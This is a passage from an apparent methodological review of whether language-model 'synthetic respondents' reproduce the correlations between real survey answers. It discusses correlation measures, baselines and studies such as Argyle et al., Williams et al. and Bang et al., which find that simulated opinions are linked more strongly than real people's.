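Williams and colleagues use only one prompt per group, so their simulated groups have no internal correlations to compare. They instead correlate the groups' average answers, which can give a very different result. Suppose that 80 percent of people in one half of a sample support each of two policies, that 20 percent in the other half do, and that the two opinions are unrelated within each half. The two halves' average answers would still be perfectly correlated.

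| Correlation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first half | (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.16 | 0 |
| Within the second half | (0.04 − 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.16 | 0 |
| Over all individuals | (0.34 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Between the two averages | (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2) lie on a rising line | 1 |

The 0.34 is the share of the whole sample that supports both policies, halfway between 0.64 and 0.04.

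A within-group correlation shows whether members of a group who support one policy also tend to support the other, while a between-group correlation shows whether groups with more support for one policy also have more support for the other. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose 60 percent of the first half supported both policies instead of 64 percent, and nobody in the second half did instead of 4 percent. The correlation within each half would then be −0.25, but the averages of the two halves would still correlate at 1.

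With only two groups, the group averages on two questions always correlate at 1 or −1, unless the groups have the same average on one of the questions. Williams and colleagues use ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, and people from Germany, the United States, Latin America and the Middle East. Chance can still strongly affect a correlation across ten points. The groups also overlap, since one respondent can be a man, a German and a liberal. A model that did well on this version of the test would have placed the groups correctly relative to each other, but it may still fail to reproduce which opinions go together within a group, such as among Germans.

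### From answers to correlations

Researchers usually number the answer options and compute an ordinary correlation. When a question has few options, the marginal distributions limit how high this correlation can be. Suppose that 90 percent of a group support policy A and 50 percent support policy B. The link is strongest if everyone who supports B also supports A, so that 50 percent support both. The correlation is then

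$$r_{\max} = \frac{0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{0.05}{0.15} \approx 0.33$$

A simulation that wrongly put support for both policies at 50 percent could show a correlation as high as 1. An error in the marginal distributions can therefore be mistaken for an error in the opinion structure.

The *polychoric correlation* is meant to separate how strongly two attitudes are related from how the answers to each question are distributed. It assumes that a continuous attitude lies behind each answer, that the two attitudes jointly follow a normal distribution, and that people choose the option whose range contains their attitude. The marginal distributions fix the cut-off points between options. The polychoric correlation is the correlation between the attitudes that best reproduces the observed combinations of answers. For example, if the attitudes correlate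 at 0.6, the ordinary correlation between the answers is about 0.41 when both questions split 50/50, but about 0.26 when one of them splits 90/10. The polychoric correlation is 0.6 in both cases.

Barrie and Cerina use polychoric correlations for 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. This method assumes that attitudes follow a normal distribution, which may not be true, and its estimates become unstable when hardly anyone gives some combination of answers. It also doesn't correct for the random error discussed in the previous section, because it treats whatever produced the answer that day as the person's attitude. Bang and colleagues use ordinary correlations and, in their main comparisons, first adjust the simulated marginal distributions to match the real ones. When they used polychoric correlations on one survey instead, their methods ranked in nearly the same order.

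Some questions have options with no natural order, so their answers have no meaningful average. Williams and colleagues left out 18 of their 193 questions for this reason. An alternative to leaving them out is to use Cramér's V, which measures how far two variables are from being independent, on a scale from 0 to 1. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses it to measure how strongly demographic traits determine answers, but it works equally well for two questions. Cramér's V has no sign, so it can't distinguish a positive link from a negative one.

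Correlations can't be computed for a question that every simulated respondent answers the same way. When Bang and colleagues tested one type of persona on Gemma, an open model from Google, all the simulated respondents gave the same answer about allowing an atheist to teach, so the researchers computed the correlations over the remaining questions. *Behavioral Coherence* similarly reports only three of the four parts of its questionnaire for a small Gemma model, because the model's answers to the fourth hardly varied. There is no good way to keep such questions in the correlation matrix, but leaving them out removes some of a model's worst failures from its score, so researchers should report how many they dropped.

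People also skip questions, and models sometimes give answers that match none of the options. In Williams and colleagues' data, 5 to 6 percent of the answers from persona prompts were unusable, compared with less than 3 percent of people's answers. Dropping every respondent with a missing answer probably leaves a more politically attentive sample, whose opinions are more strongly linked. A researcher can instead compute each correlation from everyone who answered both questions, but the correlations then describe slightly different samples and together may not form a valid correlation matrix. Barrie and Cerina use multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values. They combine it with bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly draws respondents at random from the sample, so that the results reflect the uncertainty.

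Survey weights correct for groups that are over- or under-represented in the sample, and they should be used in every average, variance and covariance. A simulated respondent copied from a real one can have the same weight as that person. Weights also make the estimates less precise. With weights $w_i$, the sample gives about the same precision as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ equally weighted people. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 3, this number is 800.

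The order of the answer options can create correlations by itself. When Williams and colleagues reversed the options, their models' average answers moved by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they used the reversed order in half of the draws. A researcher who simulates individual respondents should randomise the order separately for each question. If half of the respondents saw the options reversed on every question, all their answers would shift together. This would add $0.2^2/4 = 0.01$ to the covariance of every pair of questions. For questions with a variance of 0.09, it would create a correlation of about 0.11 between unrelated opinions.

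### Measures of fit

Several methods can reduce the differences between two correlation matrices to one number, and they can give conflicting results. Suppose a survey has two questions on climate and two on taxes. Among real people, the two climate questions correlate at 0.4, and so do the two tax questions. The first climate question correlates at 0.2 with the first tax question and at 0.1 with the second. The second climate question correlates at 0.1 with the first tax question and at 0.2 with the second.

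The table shows scores for three simulations of these people. "Too strong" multiplies every correlation by 1.5, and "no links" sets them all to zero. "Swapped" uses the real correlations but exchanges the second climate question with the first tax question, so some correlations are assigned to the wrong pairs of questions.

| Measure | People | Too strong | No links | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
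| Correlation of the entries | | 1 | undefined | 0.14 |
| Root mean square error | | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Frobenius distance | | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Mean absolute cross-domain correlation | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.25 |
| First component's share of variance | 0.425 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| Determinant-based dependence | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |

To compute the *correlation of the entries*, researchers list the correlations above the diagonal of each matrix and correlate the two lists. Williams and colleagues use this measure, and so does *Plausible but Not Valid*, for the 2,278 pairs formed by its 68 questions. It shows whether the model's strongest correlations are between the right pairs of questions, but not whether they are the right size, so the simulation with excessive correlations gets a perfect score.

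The score also depends on which end of each answer scale gets the high numbers. Suppose that the three correlations among three questions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25 for people and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25 for a model. The model's correlations are in the reverse order, and the score is −1. If the researcher reverses the numbering of the third question, two of the correlations change sign in both matrices and the score jumps to 0.99, though nothing about the people or the model has changed. When a questionnaire mixes positive and negative wordings, a model may therefore score high for little more than getting the signs of the correlations right. The modified RV coefficient, which *Plausible but Not Valid* also reports, avoids this problem because it doesn't subtract the average correlation first.

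The *root mean square error* measures the typical difference between a human correlation $h_i$ and the model's correlation $m_i$ over all $n$ pairs:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)^2}$$

The absolute difference between human and simulated correlations stays the same when a question's numbering is reversed, but it does not show whether the simulated correlations are too strong or too weak. If every human correlation is 0.1, a simulation whose correlations are all 0 and one whose correlations are all 0.2 both have an error of 0.1. Bang and colleagues point out that random answers pull correlations towards zero, so they can reduce the error of a simulation whose correlations are too strong. They therefore compare methods at equal test-retest reliability.

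The *Frobenius distance* is the square root of the sum of squared differences over every cell of the matrix. For $J$ questions, it equals the root mean square error times $\sqrt{J(J-1)}$. The two measures therefore rank simulations identically within one survey, but for the same error, the Frobenius distance grows with the number of questions. A distance of 1 corresponds to a root mean square error of 0.22 with five questions and 0.02 with 52.

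The *mean absolute cross-domain correlation* averages the correlations between questions on different subjects, ignoring their signs. Bang and colleagues use it to check whether a simulation links unrelated subjects too strongly. It can't show which subjects are involved or whether the correlations have the right sign. The swapped simulation scores 0.25, compared with 0.15 for people, although its correlations are no stronger overall than the real ones.

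Barrie and Cerina measure constraint by the *variance share of the first principal component*. A principal component is a weighted sum of the answers, and the first one has the weights that make it vary most from person to person. Its share of the total variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the number of questions. If every pair of questions has the same positive correlation $r$, the share is

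$$\frac{1 + (J-1)\,r}{J}$$

With 52 questions, the component's share of the variance is 0.12 for a correlation of 0.1 and 0.31 for a correlation of 0.3. The share doesn't show which questions make up the component, so the swapped simulation has exactly the same share as people. Barrie and Cerina also project the answers of models and people onto components from the General Social Survey to see whether they have the same dimensions.

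*Descriptive measures of multivariate scatter and linear dependence* (Peña and Rodríguez, 2003) introduced the *effective dependence* together with the effective variance. The effective dependence is based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, $|R|$, which is 1 when all the questions are uncorrelated. According to *A New Multiple Correlation Coefficient without Specifying the Dependent Variable* (2025), the determinant approaches 0 as linear dependence increases. It also tends to shrink as questions are added, and taking a root makes questionnaires of different lengths comparable. The software documentation *scalar summary statistics* gives the effective variance of $p$ questions as $|R|^{1/p}$. The last row of the table uses its complement, $1 - |R|^{1/p}$, to show how a determinant-based measure of dependence behaves.

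Such measures are very sensitive to near-duplicate questions. The determinant is zero whenever one answer is an exact linear combination of the others, even if the remaining questions are unrelated. Among 14 questions, a single pair with a correlation of 0.99 and no other correlations gives a dependence of 0.24, while a correlation of 0.2 between every pair gives only 0.11. A model that answers two similar questions almost identically can therefore seem to have a tightly organised worldview. The determinant also can't show which questions are linked, and it can be negative if the researcher computed the correlations from different sets of respondents.

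A researcher who reports only the component share or a determinant-based measure can miss that a model links the wrong questions. It is better to report the correlation of the entries together with the root mean square error, because the correlation mainly shows whether the pattern is right and the error also reflects how strong the pattern is.

### Chance and a second human sample

The *permutation baseline* is the score expected when answers to different questions are unrelated. The researcher shuffles the answers to each question separately among the respondents, then scores the result as if it came from a model. Shuffling preserves the distribution of answers to each question but leaves only chance correlations between questions. Williams and colleagues shuffled their ten group averages 1,000 times. The shuffled matrices had an average correlation of −0.004 with the human matrix and an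 average root mean square error of 0.849.

The permutation baseline's error of 0.849 is larger than the error a matrix of zeros would have. Shuffled values for ten groups still correlate by chance, with a variance of 1/9, or 0.11. Subtracting this from 0.849² leaves 0.61. Its square root, 0.78, is the typical size of the human between-group correlations, and so roughly the error of a matrix of zeros. A model could therefore beat the permutation baseline on this measure without getting any link right, if its correlations were close enough to zero. With hundreds of individual respondents, chance correlations are small, so the baseline and a matrix of zeros have almost the same error.

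Shuffling the questions is a stricter check than shuffling the answers. If the researcher randomly relabels the questions in the model's matrix, the correlations keep their strength but move to other pairs. If a model beats this baseline, at least some of its correlations are between the right pairs of questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* shuffles the questions this way when comparing the underlying factors in human and model answers.

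A baseline can also show how much of the correlation between answers is explained by one trait. Without using a language model, Bang and colleagues drew each respondent's answers from the real distribution of answers within that respondent's party. On their 14-question survey, the resulting cross-domain correlations were about half as strong as the real ones.

The *human benchmark* is the score that one sample of real people gets when compared with another. It is never perfect, because correlations vary from sample to sample. If the true correlation is weak, an estimate from $n$ people has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so estimates from two samples of that size typically differ by about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.11 for samples of 155 people and 0.045 for samples of 1,000.

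For the correlation of the entries, the benchmark also depends on how much the true correlations differ from pair to pair. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, the entries of two human matrices correlate at about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1/n}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.1, a second sample of people would score 0.61 in a survey of 155 people and 0.91 in a survey of 1,000. A model that scores 0.6 would be about as good as a second sample in the small survey and clearly worse in the large one.

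Bang and colleagues have 155 people per sample on their 14-question survey. They repeatedly draw half of the test respondents and compare their answers with the simulated ones and with those of an equally large sample of other real people. Equal sizes matter because a researcher can simulate as many respondents as the budget allows, and a very large simulation has almost no sampling error of its own. A model may therefore appear to beat the human benchmark only because it has more respondents. In the example with 155 real people, a perfect simulation of unlimited size would score 0.78, compared with 0.61 for two human samples.

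Williams and colleagues randomly split the people in each of their ten groups into halves. The correlation matrices from the two halves correlated at 0.999, with a root mean square error of 0.006, because an average over many people differs little between halves. This benchmark measures how much the correlations depend on which people the survey reached, but not on which groups were chosen. The confidence intervals for the models' scores have the same limitation, since they come from resampling the 500 answers to each question. Each correlation is based on only ten points, one per group, so a different set of groups could change the scores by much more than those intervals suggest.

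## Does a model that matches each question's answers also match the correlations?

A model that matches each question's answers does not reliably match the correlations. When Williams and colleagues compared two ways of simulating the same groups, the one that better matched the distribution of answers to each question (the marginal distributions) did worse on the pattern of correlations. In another experiment, with 232 versions of a simulation, how well a version matched the marginal distributions was almost unrelated to how well it matched a correlation. The results of the earliest test, on GPT-3, had looked much more encouraging.

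### GPT-3 and the 2016 election survey

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents and set four conditions that a model should meet first. One of them, *pattern correspondence*, requires the model's answers to show the same relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human answers. Argyle and colleagues deliberately set no numerical threshold.

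They tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, against the 2016 American National Election Studies. They chose 12 items: gender, race, age, education, church attendance, feelings about the flag, talking about politics, interest in politics, ideology, party, whether the person voted, and for whom. For each of 4,270 respondents, they wrote an interview that gave the person's real answers to 11 of the items and ended with the twelfth question for GPT-3 to answer. Repeating this for every item took more than 50,000 prompts. For the analysis, they merged the two voting items and kept the 1,782 people with complete human and simulated answers.

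They then computed Cramér's V, the unsigned measure of association, for every pair of variables. The human value links two real answers. The simulated value links one real answer from the prompt to GPT-3's answer to the other question. These are five of the 110 pairings in their appendix:

| Real answer in the prompt | Answer from GPT-3 | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Vote | 0.48 | 0.37 |
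| Ideology | Party | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Interest in politics | Talks about politics | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Ideology | Church attendance | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Talks about politics | Church attendance | 0.01 | 0.18 |

On average, the simulated values were 0.026 lower than the human ones, and most of the strongest human links were also among GPT-3's strongest. Argyle and colleagues called this "a stunning correspondence". It seemed to show that the model had learned how Americans' traits, attitudes and behaviour are related, not just one average American view.

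The 0.026 figure understates GPT-3's errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The mean absolute difference over the 110 pairings is about 0.055, a third of the average human association of 0.16. The human and simulated values correlate at about 0.72, so GPT-3 reproduced much of the pattern, but with large errors on some pairs.

Some of the agreement is also an artefact of the measure. Every pairing that involves age has a Cramér's V between 0.18 and 0.25, both for people and for GPT-3. The appendix gives age in single years, and Cramér's V rises by chance when a variable has many categories. With 73 possible ages and 1,782 people, unrelated answers would have a value of about √(72/1,782), or 0.20. Leaving age out barely changes the correlation of 0.72, but it raises the mean absolute difference to 0.064.

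### Real answers in the prompt

A more serious objection is that GPT-3 was given each person's real answers to closely related questions. Predicting someone's vote from their party and ideology requires only a few well-known facts about American politics. In Argyle and colleagues' separate study of vote choice, GPT-3's predictions depended heavily on such cues. For the 2020 election, its predictions and people's reported votes had a tetrachoric correlation (the polychoric correlation for yes-or-no answers) of 0.94 overall and 1.00 among strong partisans. The correlation was 0.02 among independents, whose party identification gave GPT-3 little information about their vote.

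Argyle and colleagues also recomputed the associations using only GPT-3's answers and found a similar pattern. But GPT-3 had produced each answer from a prompt containing the same person's real answers to the other questions. It predicted party from the real vote and vote from the real party, so the human link between the two carried over into the simulated data. Someone simulating a group without a survey would have no real answers to put in the prompt.

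The test also used few variables, and none was an opinion on a specific policy. Four were demographic traits, and several others were about political habits. The test could therefore show whether GPT-3 linked ideology to voting, but not whether it linked views on taxes to views on climate.

GPT-3's marginal distributions were poor. Of its simulated respondents, 76 percent were male, compared with 48 percent in the survey, and 97 percent were white, compared with 80 percent. Among respondents with a recorded vote, 52 percent of the simulated ones and 8 percent of the real ones had voted for someone other than Trump or Clinton. A model can therefore reproduce associations fairly well while getting the answers to single questions badly wrong.

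The result also depended on the settings. At a *temperature* of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), GPT-3's associations were slightly too weak. At a temperature close to zero, they were too strong by 0.059 on average and by 0.70 in the worst case, and GPT-3 made every respondent white. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated the test with 66 other combinations of choices. The correlation between the human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who made different but equally defensible choices could have concluded that the model failed.

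Later work on ChatGPT found averages close to the human ones but many wrong relationships between respondents' traits and their opinions. According to the online review *AI-generated survey data*, the political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions about feelings towards social groups. Its average ratings fell within one standard deviation of those in the American National Election Studies, which is a loose standard. In regressions of the ratings on respondents' traits, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. These coefficients relate traits to opinions rather than opinions to each other, but errors in them also distort the correlations between opinions when a researcher draws each answer separately.

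### Broad personas and detailed ones

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, object that Argyle and colleagues checked agreement mainly within broad groups. Li and colleagues test whether a model's answers for narrow groups add up to its answers for the broad group that contains them. They call this structural consistency, which is different from opinion structure. Real survey data always have this property because both totals count the same people.

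The researchers asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 two questions, one on abortion and one on unauthorised immigrants. The simplest personas specified only sex, while the most detailed covered 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. When personas had up to three traits, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly answered that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When religion was added, their most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. For women, GPT-4's agreement with the survey fell from about 0.5 with the simplest persona to about 0.35 when the researchers combined its answers for the most detailed personas.

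Li and colleagues' result matters for studies that correlate answers to different questions, although their own study does not do this. Simulated respondents in such studies need varied and usually detailed personas, and a good match obtained by prompting for "a woman" may disappear once the simulation uses them.

The models also made narrow groups too uniform. In 40 percent of the subgroups, more than 95 percent of the real respondents gave the same answer on abortion. GPT-4's answers were that uniform in 80 percent of the subgroups on abortion and in nearly all of them on immigration. The survey has about 16 people per subgroup on average, so some real subgroups look unanimous only because they are small, and the true gap is probably larger.

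Li and colleagues suggest that models become uniform because training rewards them for guessing the right answer. If a share $p_i$ of a group gives answer $i$ and the model gives it with probability $q_i$, the chance that the model matches a randomly chosen member is

$$U = \sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

A model matches individual people's answers most often when it always gives the most common answer. In a group that splits 80 to 20, a model that reproduces the split matches 68 percent of the time, and one that always gives the majority answer matches 80 percent of the time. However, the second model's answers have no variation and therefore no correlations. This argument does not fit standard next-word training well, because that training penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, and the penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the true shares. The argument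 fits better with later training stages that reward preferred answers.

### Fine-tuning against persona prompts

Williams and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of fit. They tried to make Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer like each of ten groups, using either persona prompts or OpinionGPT, which adds a separate set of trained weights to the model for each group. OpinionGPT's developers trained these weights on Reddit forums where members of a group answer questions, such as a forum where Germans do so. Williams and colleagues tested both methods on the same World Values Survey questions.

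The fine-tuned model, OpinionGPT, matched the survey's marginal distributions better than the unmodified model did for all ten groups, and it improved the fit more than persona prompting did for eight of them. Persona prompting improved the fit for every group except liberals, but it also made the answers less varied, often reducing them to a single option. OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than people's.

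Williams and colleagues then correlated the groups' average answers and repeated the comparison after combining the questions into 12 topics. In the table, "pattern" is the correlation between the entries of the human and simulated matrices, and "error" is the root mean square error.

| | Persona prompts | OpinionGPT | Permutation baseline | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, pattern | 0.158 | 0.090 | −0.004 | 0.999 |
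| Questions, error | 0.679 | 0.638 | 0.849 | 0.006 |
| Topics, pattern | 0.240 | −0.018 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Topics, error | 0.676 | 0.718 | 0.914 | 0.011 |

Persona prompting matched the pattern of correlations better at both levels but had the larger error on individual questions. Both methods were far from the human benchmark. The typical human correlation in this comparison was about 0.78, so errors of 0.64 and 0.68 are more than four fifths of that size.

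At the topic level, OpinionGPT's pattern of correlations matched the human pattern no better than chance. Its error was still smaller than that of a matrix of zeros (0.718 versus about 0.85). Since OpinionGPT did not link the right topics, this improvement must come from the overall level of its correlations, which was closer to the human average than zero is.

A model can match the marginal distributions better but the correlations worse, because correlations across groups depend only on how the groups differ from one another. Suppose three groups' average answers to each of two questions are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The two questions then correlate perfectly across the groups. A model that adds 0.30 to every average keeps the correlation at 1. Another model gets the first question's averages exactly right but gives 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 on the second. Its averages are never off by more than 0.10,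 but its correlation is −1.

Williams and colleagues suggest that something similar happened here. OpinionGPT has separate weights for each group, which may differ in ways unrelated to real differences between the groups, while persona prompting uses one model for all of them. They did not test this explanation.

The experiment covers one small model and one collection of fine-tuned weights, trained on Reddit posts rather than survey answers. It shows that a model can match each question's answers without matching the correlations between questions, but it cannot establish that fine-tuning generally makes the correlations less accurate or that a current large model would score so low. It also correlates group averages, so it cannot show which opinions go together within a group.

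### Dutch respondents and their digital personas

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each predict answers that 500 individual members of the LISS panel gave in 2023. LISS is a Dutch survey that questions the same people repeatedly. The simplest persona given to the models listed 34 background facts, such as age and income. The others added a written summary of the person's earlier answers, and two also included the earlier answers most relevant to the new questions.

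The extra information improved the marginal distributions considerably. On a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4 scored 0.530 with no information about the respondent, 0.375 with background facts and 0.306 with the fullest persona. Gemini reached 0.301. Predictions for individuals improved less. GPT-5.4's share of exact matches rose from 48 to 53 percent.

To see whether the relations among answers improved too, Jia and colleagues grouped the real people and the simulated people separately into clusters with similar answers, then checked whether the same individuals ended up together. Their measure is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.011 or lower in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 with one of the fuller personas, which scored 0.133 but matched the marginal distributions less well than the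 other two models did with the same kind of persona.

This does not show that the correlations were wrong, because a simulation could reproduce every correlation in the group and still fail the cluster test by giving the right combinations of answers to the wrong individuals. Real people's answers also change between interviews, so even a second round of human answers might not produce the same clusters. Jia and colleagues' main results include no such human comparison, so it is hard to know how far above zero a good simulation should score. The study does show that large gains on single questions brought almost no gain in identifying which people resemble each other. Models fine-tuned on one survey question at a time can have the same problem.

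### Using marginal fit as a proxy

Marginal distributions are easier to check than correlations, so researchers might hope that a model chosen for matching the distributions will also match the correlations. Cummins tested this more directly than anyone else. He simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one comparing their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. He used 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, amount of demographic information, and question format.

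Among the real people, the two scales correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. For the 232 combinations with usable results, Cummins correlated the error in each scale's marginal distribution with the error in the correlation between the scales. If a good fit on one went with a good fit on the other, the result should be clearly positive, but it was −0.13 for the first scale and 0.07 for the second.

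The simulated correlations averaged 0.21, close to the human value, but they varied so widely that a single simulation could be far off. Random sampling was not the main cause of this variation, because the simulations run at a temperature of zero covered the full range.

The evidence still comes from a single correlation among 85 people, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the real sample in two, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the real one by 0.26. Because the real correlation is so uncertain, some simulations that looked wrong may have been close to the truth, and others may have looked right by luck.

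The best-performing simulation was probably one of those that matched by chance. It used a small GPT-5 model that received no demographic information and answered each scale in a separate call. In 89 percent of the splits, its correlation was closer to that of one half of the people than the other half's was. But identical prompts and separate calls give an expected correlation of zero, so any other value would be a chance result in a sample of 85. Someone choosing among hundreds of simulations by their fit to one correlation can easily pick a coincidental match.

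Marginal fit is thus a poor guide to correlations. A model that scores well on it may still combine the answers incorrectly, and one that scores badly can get the associations roughly right, as GPT-3 did with its strange electorate. Someone who needs only the share supporting a policy can reasonably choose a model by its marginal distributions. Anyone who wants to know who supports both of two policies has to check the joint answers against real ones, preferably for many pairs of questions. None of these experiments did that for policy opinions among the individual members of a group, so they don't establish whether models usually link such opinions too weakly or too strongly.

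## Are simulated respondents' opinions linked more strongly than real people's?

In most tests of recent models, simulated respondents' opinions are linked more strongly than real people's, at least when the persona describes each respondent by a short list of traits. In the broadest comparison, Barrie and Cerina had 28 language models answer 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. Constraint, the strength of the links between opinions, was substantially higher among the simulated respondents than among the real ones. The simulations also gave too much weight to the main dimension of disagreement and lacked secondary structure found in real people's opinions.

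For example, a survey might ask two questions on taxes and two on abortion. Suppose that among real people, questions on the same subject correlate at 0.4 and questions on different subjects at 0.1. The first principal component, which separates people who are left-wing on both subjects from people who are right-wing on both, then accounts for 40 percent of the variance. The second separates people who are left-wing on taxes and right-wing on abortion from people with the opposite combination, and it accounts for 30 percent. If the correlations in a simulation are 0.6 and 0.5 respectively, the first component's share rises to 65 percent and the second's falls to 15 percent. The simulated group then has far fewer people like Baldassarri and Goldberg's "alternatives", who are conservative on moral questions and liberal on economic ones, or the reverse.

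In a preprint, Barrie and Cerina also held the traits in the personas constant, which lowered constraint far more among the models than among people. Simulated opinions thus correlate mainly because the personas have different traits, while the opinions of real people with the same traits still correlate. However, drawing each answer separately would produce the same result by itself, whatever the model has learned.

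### Three American surveys

Bang and colleagues measured how much more strongly opinions are linked among simulated respondents than among real people. Each persona listed the demographic traits, party and ideology of a real person from one of three American surveys. Two of these are the 14-question policy survey and the General Social Survey sample described earlier. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, answered all three surveys, and GPT-6.1-Sol answered the policy survey. The table gives each result as a multiple of the figure for real people.

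| Survey and model | Cross-domain correlation | Gap between the parties | Spread within parties | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Policy, Gemma | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Policy, GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
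| Spending, Qwen | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Spending, Gemma | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |

Two samples of real people differed by at most 8 percent in the first column and 20 percent in the last. In the two surveys that had multiple questions on the same subject, the correlations between those questions were also too high, but less so, at 1.2 to 2.4 times the human level. Bang and colleagues compare the simulated public to a population of Converse's ideologues.

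The figures in the last column are so high because the simulated parties are too far apart and their members agree too much with one another. Suppose there are equally many Democrats and Republicans, and their average answers to a question differ by 0.7 times the standard deviation within each party. Party then explains 11 percent of the variance. With a gap 2.23 times as large and a standard deviation within each party 0.41 times as large, as in the GPT-6.1-Sol simulation, party explains 78 percent. If party were the only thing connecting two such questions, their correlation would rise from 0.11 to 0.78.

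Models seem to give ideology too much weight outside the United States as well. *Ideology and Policy Preferences in Synthetic Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models on labour policy in South Korea. The models overemphasised people's ideology on politically charged topics, and the problem was worse in fully synthetic data.

Random error weakens the correlations between real people's answers. Models may leave out this error, but that can't be the main reason their simulated respondents' opinions are linked more strongly in Bang and colleagues' data. After a correction to the marginal distributions, the test-retest reliability of Qwen's simulated respondents on the policy survey was only 62 percent of the human level. This should have weakened their correlations, yet their opinions on different subjects still correlated 1.54 times as strongly as people's. Gemma's respondents were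 about as reliable as people (109 percent), and their correlations across subjects were 2.43 times the human level.

### Correcting each question separately

Those figures of 1.54 and 2.43 also mean that the excess remains when every question has the right marginal distribution. Bang and colleagues correct the distributions by mapping the lowest simulated answers to the lowest real ones and continuing up the scale. This changes the answers but keeps the personas in the same order, so a persona that leaned further right than another on some question still does afterwards.

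In the simplest case, a model's answers are one point too high and half as spread out as people's. Subtracting a point and doubling the spread corrects both errors, but shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation. The table shows how much two kinds of correction reduced the cross-domain correlations, which are again given as multiples of the human level.

| Survey and model | Uncorrected | Matched to the whole sample | Matched within each party | Second sample of people |
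|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 1.73 | 1.54 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| Policy, Gemma | 2.80 | 2.43 | 2.03 | 1.07 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 2.36 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 3.23 | 2.04 | 1.55 | 1.08 |

Matching the whole sample removed more than half of the excess on the General Social Survey, though some of that improvement may only be added noise. Some of the survey's questions have only two options, and on these the correction has to turn some supporters into opponents, choosing them independently for each question. Suppose the same 80 of 100 simulated respondents support two policies, but only 50 of 100 real people support each one. Switching 30 random supporters on each question lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.25, even though the model is no better at predicting which opinions go together.

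The second correction gives Democrats, independents and Republicans each the right average on every question. The parties are then no longer too far apart, so any remaining excess must come from correlations among members of the same party. On the policy survey, most of Gemma's excess remained. People in one party still differ in ideology, education, age, race and how strongly they support the party, and these differences probably shift the model's answers on many subjects in the same direction.

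### Philosophers and Europeans

Party cannot be the whole explanation, because something similar happens when the persona does not mention one. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, had seven models simulate 277 professional philosophers and compared the results with the philosophers' own answers to 100 questions from PhilPapers, a survey of the profession. The personas listed each philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. The six leading components explained 22 percent of the variance among the real philosophers and 28 to 34 percent among the simulated ones. The real philosophers also disagreed more on individual questions, with 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the simulated answers.

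The models overstated how strongly philosophers' specialisms are linked to their views. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in the philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with a biological view of personal identity. No correlation between a trait and a position was above 0.57 among the 277 real philosophers, or above 0.29 in the full survey of 1,785. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the simulations they were 69 points more likely. Some of the simulated links were real. For example, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, and GPT-5.1 reproduced that.

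The real philosophers skipped 81 percent of the questions, leaving an average of about 53 answers to each. So few answers make the correlations noisy, which tends to increase the share of variance explained by the leading components. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain why that share was lower among people, but the skipped questions might, if philosophers skipped them for reasons connected with their views. The best model's correlation matrix correlated with the human one at only 0.16, but if the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.1, even a second sample of 53 philosophers would correlate with the first at only about 0.35.

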